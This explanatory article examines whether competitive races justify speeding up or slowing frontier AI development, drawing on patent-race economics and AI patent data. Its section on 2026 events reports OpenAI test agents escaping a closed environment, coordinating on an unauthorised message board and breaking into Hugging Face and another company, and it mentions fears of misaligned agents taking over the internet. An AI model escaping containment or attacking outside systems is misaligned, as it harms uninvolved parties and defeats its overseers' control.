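# Competitive dynamics and patent races as an argument for slowing or accelerating AI development

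## The argument for speed and the argument for slowing

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Of the handful that exist, the leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns. Meta competes with them. Microsoft and Amazon also build models, but their chief executives have said in public that others may take the lead, as Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes that easier to say. China's developers include DeepSeek. Governments have their own interests, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

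The people who run AI companies often say that they would like to go more slowly but cannot, because a rival would pull ahead. Economists have long studied such contests as patent races, in which several parties spend on research and the first to succeed takes all or most of the reward, with or without a legal patent. Their work also supports the argument for slowing down, because if each company is racing because the others are, the whole field may be moving faster than its members would have chosen together.

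### What slowing down can mean

Restraint is any deliberate choice to develop capabilities more slowly than one could. A pause stops capability development completely for some time. Pacing keeps capability research going below full speed, while existing models stay in use. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has pacing in mind when he says that progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* points to a "collective fatalism" in the industry as a reason for not stopping altogether. If somebody will invent the technology sooner or later, an indefinite pause is not practical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time.

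It also matters whether restraint is unilateral, binding one developer or country but not its rivals, or comes from a common rule that binds every competitor. Both a pause and pacing can take either form. In 2023 campaigners wanted every laboratory to pause together. In August 2026 OpenAI unilaterally paused work on some of its own models while it investigated safety problems.

Participants in the debate do not always distinguish pausing AI development from pacing it. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. A moratorium would pause development, but the company heads who had set off the debate three days earlier had proposed pacing it.

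### The argument for speed

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen as writers who have argued, in one version or another, that a developer that slows down only lets a rival press ahead. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Being first brings a large prize.
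2. A developer that slows down loses its lead and does not regain it.
3. A rival's victory would be worse than one's own hurried victory.
4. Nobody can bind the rivals to slow down too.

If all four hold, a developer should keep up its speed, even one that believes haste to be dangerous.

The prize in premise 1 is how much more the winner gets than the losers. For a company, the prize is mainly commercial leadership, and the sums are large. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. For a state, the prize is military and political advantage.

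Premise 2 concerns the lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current position. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the fear of losing it as the industry's own objection to restraint. Leads in AI have been short. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), it told US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead. Five months later DeepSeek had caught up. A half-year pause would have used up that lead, but OpenAI lost it without pausing. The second half of the premise, that a lost lead stays lost, looks weaker. Siegler describes how Google started late, caught up, perhaps even took the lead, and then fell behind again. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over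 China is about nine times the computing power, not a few months of research, and that the United States therefore has room to pace its AI development.

Premise 3 gives the public a reason it might care who wins the race, which would otherwise matter only to the companies and their shareholders. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, is among those who argue that slowing down lets adversaries without the same safety concerns catch up (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours pacing but accepts a good part of this premise. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Including the word "hurried" in the premise means accepting that haste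 makes one's own victory worse, so the remaining question is whether losing would be worse still.

The best-known exchange on premise 4 took place at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with it. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Part of the difficulty is legal, even within one country, because some forms of coordination between competitors need government support.

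The strength of the argument depends on who the rival is. Premise 3 is hard to defend when both rivals are American companies, because each would have to believe the other is markedly more reckless or less fit to win. Premise 4 is also doubtful in that case, since one government has authority over both. Both premises are much easier to believe when the rivals are the United States and China. A company that cites China as its reason for not slowing down, when its nearest competitor is another American company, is relying on premises that are more plausible for a different race.

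### The argument for slowing

Gan gives the most precise version of the argument for slowing. The first developer to succeed wins the prize, but a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful system, would harm everyone. Each developer therefore weighs the full benefit of its own speed against only part of the danger, and moves faster than the developers would choose together.

In an example with invented numbers, three developers each own a business worth 100, which a catastrophe would wipe out. By hurrying, one developer can raise its expected winnings by 2, all at the expense of the other two, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The added risk lowers the expected value of each of the three businesses by 1. The developer that hurries therefore comes out ahead by 1, whatever the others do, so all three hurry. Their gains cancel out, the chance of catastrophe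 rises by three percentage points, and each is worse off by 3 than if nobody had hurried.

This example shows two separate problems. The gain of 2 comes entirely from the rivals' losses, which economists call business stealing. The rivals also bear two thirds of the added danger to the three businesses, though they had no say in it. This is the hazard externality.

"Jointly" here refers only to the developers, since Gan's standard is the speed that would serve them best as a group. That standard leaves out losses to people outside the industry, who bear the danger without owning any of the business. It also leaves out customers, who would get useful products later if development slowed. Such delays can do real harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The argument for slowing thus shows that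 developers go faster than is best for them as a group, but it leaves open what speed would be best for everyone.

Commentators, including Martin, tend to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, that means each side does better by pressing on no matter what the other does, as the three developers above do. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, finds this pattern when the risk is low relative to the profit from further development. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The Davos answers sound more like this second case, which is more hopeful because firms that would gladly stop together mainly need to be sure that the others will stop too, whereas firms in a true prisoner's dilemma need a penalty to hold them back.

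Both arguments rest on premise 1. If coming first brought little, a developer would lose little by slowing down and would have little reason to rush. There would still be some case for slowing, because a developer that ignores the danger to others will go somewhat too fast just to get its income sooner. But in Gan's baseline calibration, most of the excess speed comes from the contest for the prize.

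The conclusions that no developer should slow down alone and that all should slow down together are compatible, and Amodei evidently accepts both. In practice, the choice between them depends on premise 4, whether anyone can bind every serious competitor at once. If someone can, the competitive case for speed fails, because a rule that delays everyone equally doesn't change any developer's chance of winning. If no one can, no developer acting alone can prevent the loss described in the argument for slowing. The dispute then depends on premises 2 and 3, which concern how much of its lead a careful developer can give up and how bad it would be to lose.

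### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signers included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signers described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

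The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the companies would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it has held up badly because DeepSeek later closed a gap of about six months so quickly.

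No pause followed. By September 2023 the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Max Tegmark, who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work. He added that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

The debate over whether to speed up or slow down AI development intensified again in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) it was testing had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

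In August the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents, not the one or two first reported, had attacked Hugging Face over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident is a real example of the hazard externality, because OpenAI decided to develop the models and the damage fell on a company that had no part in that decision.

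A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted senior executives among the signers. The signers described each company and each country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which amounts to premises 2 and 4. They asked the US government to help build the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

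The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. According to Berkowitz's chronology, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing. Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that shield established companies from new competitors. The suspicion deserves some weight, because a common rule preserves the leaders' advantage. But Sacks did not address premise 4. A company that declines to slow down alone may be insincere, or it may mean what it says about its rivals. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed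 for the state-run *Global Times* distrusted both American camps and believed that each planned to contain China. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a White House accord on safety audits, which does not limit the speed of development.

### What the extra time is for

Neither argument so far gives a reason to think slower development would be safer. Amodei raises this point against the 2023 letter. He writes that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thinks it had no good answer because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control stronger systems would, in his view, have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

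By 2026, he thought the models themselves had changed the answer. They now misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct, which makes them useful for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He believes that spending an extra year or two on that work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks there is less time than before, because AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

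The signers of the 2023 call for a six-month pause wanted to use the time to write safety protocols that would make powerful systems more accurate and transparent (PR Newswire, 2023), and the organisers hoped that the pause would also build political will for oversight. Amodei's objection is strong against a pause for laboratory research on that year's models, but weaker against a pause for building institutions, because that work does not require a dangerous model to experiment on. If governments had worked out in 2023 how to verify a limit on training, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later would have had less to ask for.

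In Gan's model, slower development has two opposite effects on risk. Safety researchers know more by the time each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends more months exposed to each level. Delay lowers the total risk if safety knowledge grows fast enough. If safety research yields nothing in the added months, delay only lengthens exposure and can increase the total risk, even when every competitor slows down.

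## Patent races in economics

The idea that rivals work faster than they would if they set their pace together comes from a few papers economists published between 1979 and 1987. These papers are about ordinary, harmless inventions, so the only stakes are the prize, the cost of the research and the length of the wait. They show how much of the case for slowing down would hold even if the technology posed no danger.

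Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set up the contest in the form that most later models share. Several identical firms each decide how much to spend on research. Spending more raises a firm's success rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. The first firm to succeed wins a prize V, and the others get nothing. Loury had each firm pay for all its research at the outset. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model, in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, so that firms keep paying until one of them wins. That suits AI better, since a frontier developer keeps paying for chips and staff for as long as it stays in the contest.

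### The basic model

Suppose there are n firms, and firm i picks a success rate hᵢ at a running cost of c(hᵢ) a year. Let H be the sum of all the firms' rates and r the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a sum is worth if it comes later. In a short interval dt, firm i wins V with probability hᵢ dt and pays c(hᵢ) dt. The race is still open at time t with probability e^(−Ht), and money received then is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today. Adding up over all future dates gives the firm's expected value:

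Wᵢ = (hᵢV − c(hᵢ)) / (r + H)

The rivals' rates appear only in the denominator, where they are added to the discount rate, r. A faster rival therefore affects a firm just as a higher discount rate would, by making later winnings count for less.

To find the firm's best rate, differentiate Wᵢ with respect to hᵢ, holding the rivals' rates fixed, and set the result to zero. This gives (V − c′(hᵢ))(r + H) = hᵢV − c(hᵢ). Dividing both sides by r + H leaves a simple rule, which Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, his Oxford thesis, also derives:

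c′(hᵢ) = V − Wᵢ

The left side is the cost of a small increase in speed. The right side is the value of success, V, minus the value of still being in the race, which the firm gives up when the race ends.

If the firms instead chose their rates together to maximize the sum of their values, the same steps would give c′(h) = V − nW. The two rules differ by (n − 1)W because when one firm succeeds, each of the other n − 1 firms loses W, the value of still being in the race, and a racing firm ignores that loss. This difference is the exact size of the business-stealing effect. Firms in Loury's model ignore the same loss, and he concluded that for any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for them jointly.

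Suppose two firms are pursuing a prize of V = 1, with a discount rate of r = 0.1. Each firm has a yearly success rate h and pays running costs of c = h²/2, so c′(h) = h. The expected value to each firm is W = (h − h²/2)/(0.1 + 2h). If the firms race, each sets h = 1 − W, which gives 1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0 and h ≈ 0.70. If they choose h together, they set h = 1 − 2W, which gives h² + 0.1h − 0.1 = 0 and h ≈ 0.27. The expected wait is 1/(2h) years, or about 0.7 years if they race and 1.9 years if they choose together.

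| | Success rate of each firm | Expected wait | Present value of the prize | Present value of all research costs | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.70 | 0.72 years | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Joint choice | 0.27 | 1.85 years | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Racing brings the prize more than a year earlier, which is worth 0.09 to the two firms together, but it adds 0.21 to their research spending. Part of the waste is duplicated effort, since both firms pay for the same search and only one wins the prize. Part comes from rising costs, because each racing firm works 2.6 times as fast at 6.6 times the running cost. A single firm with no rival would be worth 0.64, slightly more than the two racing firms combined. The second firm's entry therefore slightly lowers the industry's total profits, though it cuts the wait from 2.8 years to 0.72.

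Each firm gains by breaking the agreement. If both agree on a rate of 0.27, a firm that breaks the agreement does best at a rate of 0.57. Its value rises from 0.36 to 0.43, while the other firm's falls to 0.25, less than it would have been in an open race. The restraint of one firm still slows the other somewhat, from the 0.70 of the open race to 0.57, because a slower rival is less of a threat.

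When more firms join the race in Loury's model, each firm invests less, though the discovery still comes sooner because there are more firms. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm works harder. Vickers points out that these results conflict less than they seem to, because Loury's firms invest a lump sum, while Lee and Wilde's spend at a yearly rate until the race ends. In the example, a third firm raises each firm's success rate from 0.70 to 0.81, but each firm's expected research spending falls from 0.16 to 0.13 because the race ends sooner. Under either form of spending, each firm invests too much and too many firms enter, as Loury concluded. If entry is free and small laboratories are inefficient, firms keep joining until expected profit falls to zero and research costs use up the whole value of the prize.

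### Why a race can also be too slow

The calculation so far includes only the firms' gains. Inventors rarely capture the full benefit of an invention, since customers usually pay less than the product is worth to them and other firms learn from it. Lee (1978), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*, describes two ways inventors lose some of the benefit. Research results don't wear out with use, so the first buyer can resell them. A breakthrough also shows that an area of research is workable, and latecomers can then make related discoveries even if the breakthrough itself is patented. Lee quotes economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 conclusion that firms have less incentive to invest in invention than is socially desirable, even under competition. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, likewise built a model in which the market does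 too little research, and the amount does not depend on the number of firms.

Benefits to consumers and knowledge spillovers thus counteract business stealing, and the example shows roughly how large they must be to cancel it. If the discovery is worth B to society as a whole, including the 1 that still goes to the winner, the best common rate for the two firms satisfies h² + 0.1h = 0.1B. The racing rate of 0.70 is best for society when B is about 5.5, which means the winner captures about 18 percent of the total benefit. The race is too fast if the winner captures more than that and too slow if it captures less. The 18 percent comes from invented numbers and would shift with the discount rate and the cost of speed. Any version of the model has some such threshold, but the theory doesn't determine which side of it a real industry is on.

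Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, in *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, compared ways of organising the search for a technology to replace a natural resource. They found that monopoly made progress inefficiently slow, while competition for the patent made it too fast, but only when the economy's stock of the resource met certain conditions.

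A race can distort which projects firms choose as well as how fast they work. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms may do their research too fast while taking too few risks, where risk means the chance that a line of research fails, not a danger to the public. On that account, firms in a race may crowd into the projects most likely to succeed soon and neglect riskier ones that would be worth more.

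Both sides of the AI debate can therefore appeal to the same theory. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, and developers to keep only a small share of the benefit as profit, has a reason to want research to go faster than the market would take it, while someone who thinks developers are mostly competing for the same customers has a reason to want it slower. They disagree about how large these two effects are, which more theory will not settle.

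### When a small lead ends the race

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no firm can get ahead of another. A firm's chance of success next month depends only on its chosen rate, so a firm that has been searching for ten years is no closer to success than one that started this morning. Vickers remarks that these are not properly models of races, because past effort matters in a race. The models therefore cannot help assess the second premise of the argument for speed, that a developer that slows down loses its lead and does not regain it.

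*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), models races in which past research affects a firm's chances. In the first model, a firm's success rate rises with the time it has already spent on research. The project would be profitable for one firm, but both would lose money if both stayed in to the end. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once and leaves it without a competitor. The researchers call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

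The proof works backwards from later in the race. If both firms keep going, the leader is the first to accumulate enough experience to expect a profit even with its rival still in. From then on the leader will certainly stay, and the follower, who would still expect a loss, has to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits immediately rather than spend money only to give up later. This holds even though discovery is partly luck and the follower's chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's, because a follower that can never become the favourite cannot make the leader quit.

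The result changes if a follower can leapfrog the leader, jumping ahead instead of only closing the gap. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, research has two stages, and a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final product. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage suddenly takes the lead, and the former leader may then drop out. That chance can keep a trailing firm in the race, though with different costs and odds the follower still leaves at the start.

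The second way depends on secrecy. In each period, a firm can advance by one step, or by two at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only when the period ends. Two firms that are level near the end of the race both take double steps. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes double steps and sometimes quits, and the leader, unsure which to expect, varies its pace. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to single steps. The typical result is a burst of costly research followed by a monopoly. As the delay in seeing the rival's progress shrinks towards zero, the follower always quits and ε-preemption returns. A larger prize makes level firms take double steps for longer, but it makes no difference once the gap reaches two steps.

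Later work added a third reason for a trailing firm to stay in the race. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a firm can choose a risky move that may carry it far forward or fail. A follower that is not too far behind then stays in, counting on such a move to catch up. Without the risky option, a tiny lead is again decisive.

A lead in this sense also depends on more than starting position. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which player wins depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each turns money into progress. A player that starts further back can still be effectively ahead if its rival knows that this player values the prize more and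 would outspend any challenge.

The second premise of the argument for speed therefore holds only in some of these models, those in which progress is steady and visible and the market has room for only one firm. In models where progress comes in jumps or firms can hide their work, a follower may regain the lead, so a developer that loses a few months has not necessarily lost the race. Google started late in AI, caught up and fell behind again, which looks more like leapfrogging than preemption.

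### Why rivals work hardest when they are level

The preemption models focus on whether a firm stays in the race or quits. Other models let firms adjust how hard they work as the race goes on. Vickers solved one that he compares to a tug-of-war, where the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. When a player falls one stage behind, it works half as hard as it did when the two were level, while the leader's effort stays the same. When the gap is two stages, the leader works half as hard as it did when level, and the follower an eighth as hard. A player that is one stage ahead has a two-in-three chance of completing the next stage first, so leads tend to grow.

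He also worked out a race won by the first firm to finish three stages of research. The table gives the rate at which a firm works on its current stage when the prize is V = 1.

| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The figure is highest, at 0.67, when both firms have one stage left. If one firm has one stage left and the other has two, the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. A firm with three stages left against a rival with one wins about 6 percent of the time and makes little effort. Being close to the rival can matter more than being close to the end, so against a rival with three stages left, a firm with two left works harder than a firm with one left.

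*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reached the same result in its main model. Firms work hardest when they are close because an extra step is worth most when it decides who is in front. A firm far ahead or far behind gains little from working harder, since the extra effort is unlikely to change the outcome.

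An AI leader that pauses until its rival draws level may therefore bring on the fastest part of the race, with both sides working harder than before. The same reasoning offers some support to Amodei's view that a country can slow down by as much as its lead, because a wide gap reduces the pressure on both sides. But it does so by making one side the likely winner, which people who fear a monopoly in AI or distrust the leader will not see as a solution.

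### Where AI may not fit the models

A patent race has one finish line, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and use the revenue to develop the next ones. Vickers's last chapter deals with a sequence of races of this kind, in which the result of each affects the next. Fierce competition in the product market can let one firm become steadily more dominant, while milder competition can keep the lead changing hands. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, might restore something like a finish line if the first developer to reach it speeds up so much that nobody else can follow. Without it, the model of a single race exaggerates how much depends on any one lead.

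The models also assume that the winner takes the whole prize. Lee, who helped build one of them, called this assumption and that of a fixed reward "clearly unrealistic", because an innovation's earnings depend on demand and on how much the firm already produces. Fudenberg and colleagues defend a weaker assumption, that coming first usually brings a sharp jump in earnings even though a patent does not generally stop imitation.

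The firms in the two-firm example can move much too fast or too slow, with no change in their costs, depending only on how much of the reward the loser gets. If the winner gets 0.635 and the loser 0.365, the prize, meaning the winner's gain over the loser, is 0.27. Each firm then chooses a rate of 0.27, which is the rate they would have chosen together, without any agreement or enforcement. If they split the proceeds equally, each firm's rate drops to 0.15 and the wait grows to more than three years. That is too slow even for the firms, because each would rather let the other do the work.

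Finally, in these models, the loser of a patent race loses only the prize and the money it spent. It can stop spending at any time, and a firm that never entered is unharmed. This assumption may fail for AI in two ways. First, one developer's speed can also harm its rivals and people outside the race, a hazard externality that Gan adds to these older models. Second, a government may care less about winning than about preventing a rival's victory. Vickers analysed contests in which one player wants only to stop the other from winning, and found that this gives the blocking player an advantage. It can deter a rival that values the prize more, is closer to the finish and does research more efficiently.

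## Patents, secrecy and speed in the AI industry

The patent-race models do not settle what part legal patents play in AI. Patents could speed up the race if developers hurry to file first and shut others out, or slow it by letting owners stop others from using their inventions. There is little evidence that patents explain the hurry. They can somewhat slow particular companies and products, but have much less effect on the field as a whole.

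### What a patent gives and when it arrives

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in one country, usually for 20 years from the filing date. It doesn't give the owner permission to use the invention, which may fall under somebody else's broader patent. In return, the applicant must show that the invention is new and not obvious, and must describe it well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. The numbered claims at the end of the document define what the patent legally covers. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by the patent consultancy PatentVest, stresses that a patent covers a specific method, not a goal. A rival that reaches the same goal by a different method does not infringe.

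Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. They usually take longer to grant the patent, often more than two years from filing, and the owner cannot sue until they do. In the United States an applicant can pay for a faster examination, in which the patent office aims to decide within about a year.

Leads in AI have been shorter than any of these periods. DeepSeek, for example, caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in five months. If OpenAI had filed a patent application on the day it released the model, the application would normally have stayed secret for another 13 months after DeepSeek caught up. A patent therefore cannot protect such a short lead, but it can still matter years later if the whole industry still uses the method.

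The dates of OpenAI's filings also suggest that its patents follow its product schedule rather than set it. According to PatentVest, the company filed its patent on Canvas, a writing tool, three days before releasing it, and filed four of its patents on video generation the day before it announced its video model Sora. In most countries an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent, so a company has to file before it launches a product, and OpenAI seems to have done so at the last moment.

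### How companies protect their inventions

If patents don't protect a lead in AI, something else must for the lead to be worth having. Economists have asked companies in other industries what protects their inventions. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing business to rate several means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) used a 1994 survey in which managers at 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories estimated the share of recent innovations that each means had effectively protected. In both surveys, "lead time" means the head start over imitators.

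| Means of protection | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Levin and colleagues, processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, products | Cohen and colleagues, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 4.33 | 3.52 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 43% | 31% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 | not asked | not asked |
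| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Lead time ranks above patents in every column of the table. For new processes, patents rank last among the listed means in both surveys. For new products, managers rated patents as more useful than secrecy in the earlier survey, but less useful in 1994. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that both surveys covered and found that secrecy ranked first or second for products in none of them in the earlier survey, but in 24 in 1994. They could not explain the increase. Patents also rose somewhat among large firms, ranking first or second for products in 12 of the 33 industries, up from 7.

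Levin and colleagues looked closely at the 18 industries with the most responses, and drugs were the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every other means of protection. Patents rank lower in computing and electronics. In the 1994 survey, semiconductor laboratories reported that secrecy protected 60 percent of their product innovations, lead time 53 percent and patents 27 percent. For communications equipment, lead time protected 66 percent and patents 26 percent.

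Cohen and colleagues also asked why firms leave some inventions unpatented. About 65 percent of respondents said that rivals could easily invent around a patent, 55 percent said that it was hard to show that an invention was new, and 47 percent did not want to disclose the invention. All three reasons apply to AI, where many teams work on similar ideas and a published training method would help every competitor.

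Both surveys recorded managers' opinions about manufacturing, and neither covered companies that only write software. Levin and colleagues left out firms without publicly traded shares, so they heard from few start-ups. The percentages in the later survey count all innovations equally, but a firm whose patents protect a tenth of its innovations could still earn most of its profit from that tenth. Even so, Mezzanotti and Simcoe's *Innovation and Appropriability* used a nationally representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015 and again found that firms consider patents less important, on average, than other forms of protection. It also found that the minority of firms that do patent account for an overwhelming share of research spending, so large spenders do not simply ignore patents.

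AI developers may rely on secrecy even more than the manufacturers in these surveys. Levin and colleagues explain that secrecy works badly for products because customers can take them apart. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model on its own computers, so customers can use it without getting a copy. A rival can still train on the model's outputs or steal the model, and a company that releases an open-weight model deliberately gives up this secrecy.

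A drug company with a strong patent can work more slowly for years without losing its market, but a company that relies on lead time instead of patents loses its protection if it pauses. Weak patents may therefore help to keep AI developers racing. Stronger patents would not necessarily slow them down, because they would make the prize larger for firms still competing for the patent, and in the standard models a larger prize makes every firm work faster. Secrecy may also add to the pressure, as it does in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

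### What the patent counts of 2026 show

Despite this, the number of AI patents is growing very fast. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports 37,808 patent families on generative AI published in 2025, up from 18,862 in 2024 and about 14,000 in 2023. A patent family is all the filings, in any country, that cover one invention. Inventors based in China account for about three quarters of the families from 2024 and 2025 together (more than 43,000 of roughly 56,700). The United States comes second, with just over 4,380 in 2025.

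Only about 9 percent of the patent families from 2025 had led to publication in two or more jurisdictions, which WIPO treats as a sign that the applicant expects commercial value. Chinese applicants mostly file at home, though some recent families may still be published abroad. One company can also shift the totals. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, filed nearly 3,000 families in 2023 that patent offices published in 2025, accounting for about 16 percent of that year's growth.

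The companies at the front of AI development file few patent applications. *IFI Insights* (2026), a yearly survey by the patent data vendor IFI CLAIMS, counted 2,162 AI applications worldwide by Samsung in 2025, 1,822 by Huawei and 1,672 by Google. In the United States it counted 671 by Google, 585 by Microsoft, 27 by OpenAI and 7 by Anthropic. It found no patents held by DeepSeek or xAI, though DeepSeek was a joint applicant on one Chinese application, from March 2024, on building a training data set.

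The sources disagree about what OpenAI's worldwide figure of 35 means. WIPO presents it as the total that OpenAI held in late 2025. IFI CLAIMS gives it alongside the 27 American applications, which its press release *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) says OpenAI filed during 2025. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* also treats the 35 as a yearly number. The yearly reading is more likely, because a May 2025 edition of IFI CLAIMS's *IFI Insights* had already found 39 OpenAI patents, and a running total should not shrink. By July 2026 PatentVest counted 69 patent families, of which OpenAI had filed 49 itself and gained the rest by acquiring two start-ups.

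WIPO may have mistaken a yearly figure for a total, since its analysis drew on IFI data, or it may have counted inventions differently. PatentVest estimates that OpenAI's patent families describe only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, because the company files the same invention in several ways.

Even the yearly figures are uncertain. IFI CLAIMS published its survey in July 2026, when most applications filed after January 2025 were still secret. Its 2025 figures therefore probably count applications published that year, many of them filed in 2023 or 2024. Otherwise, they miss most of what companies filed in 2025. The counts also depend on definitions. PatentVest credits Anthropic with about 17 patent families, all but about one bought from others, which is hard to reconcile with the eight worldwide filings that IFI CLAIMS counted in 2025 alone.

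PatentVest reviewed each of OpenAI's patents and concluded that they protect products rather than the underlying science. They cover, for example, an agent that navigates a screen by clicking and a way to store repeated text to lower a customer's bill. PatentVest found none on model architecture, the recipe for a model's main training or alignment methods. The distinction is not clear-cut, since its own list has a group of patents on training, scaling and safety. But some of OpenAI's most influential work, including its research on how models improve with size and on training them with human feedback, can no longer be patented by anyone because the company published it.

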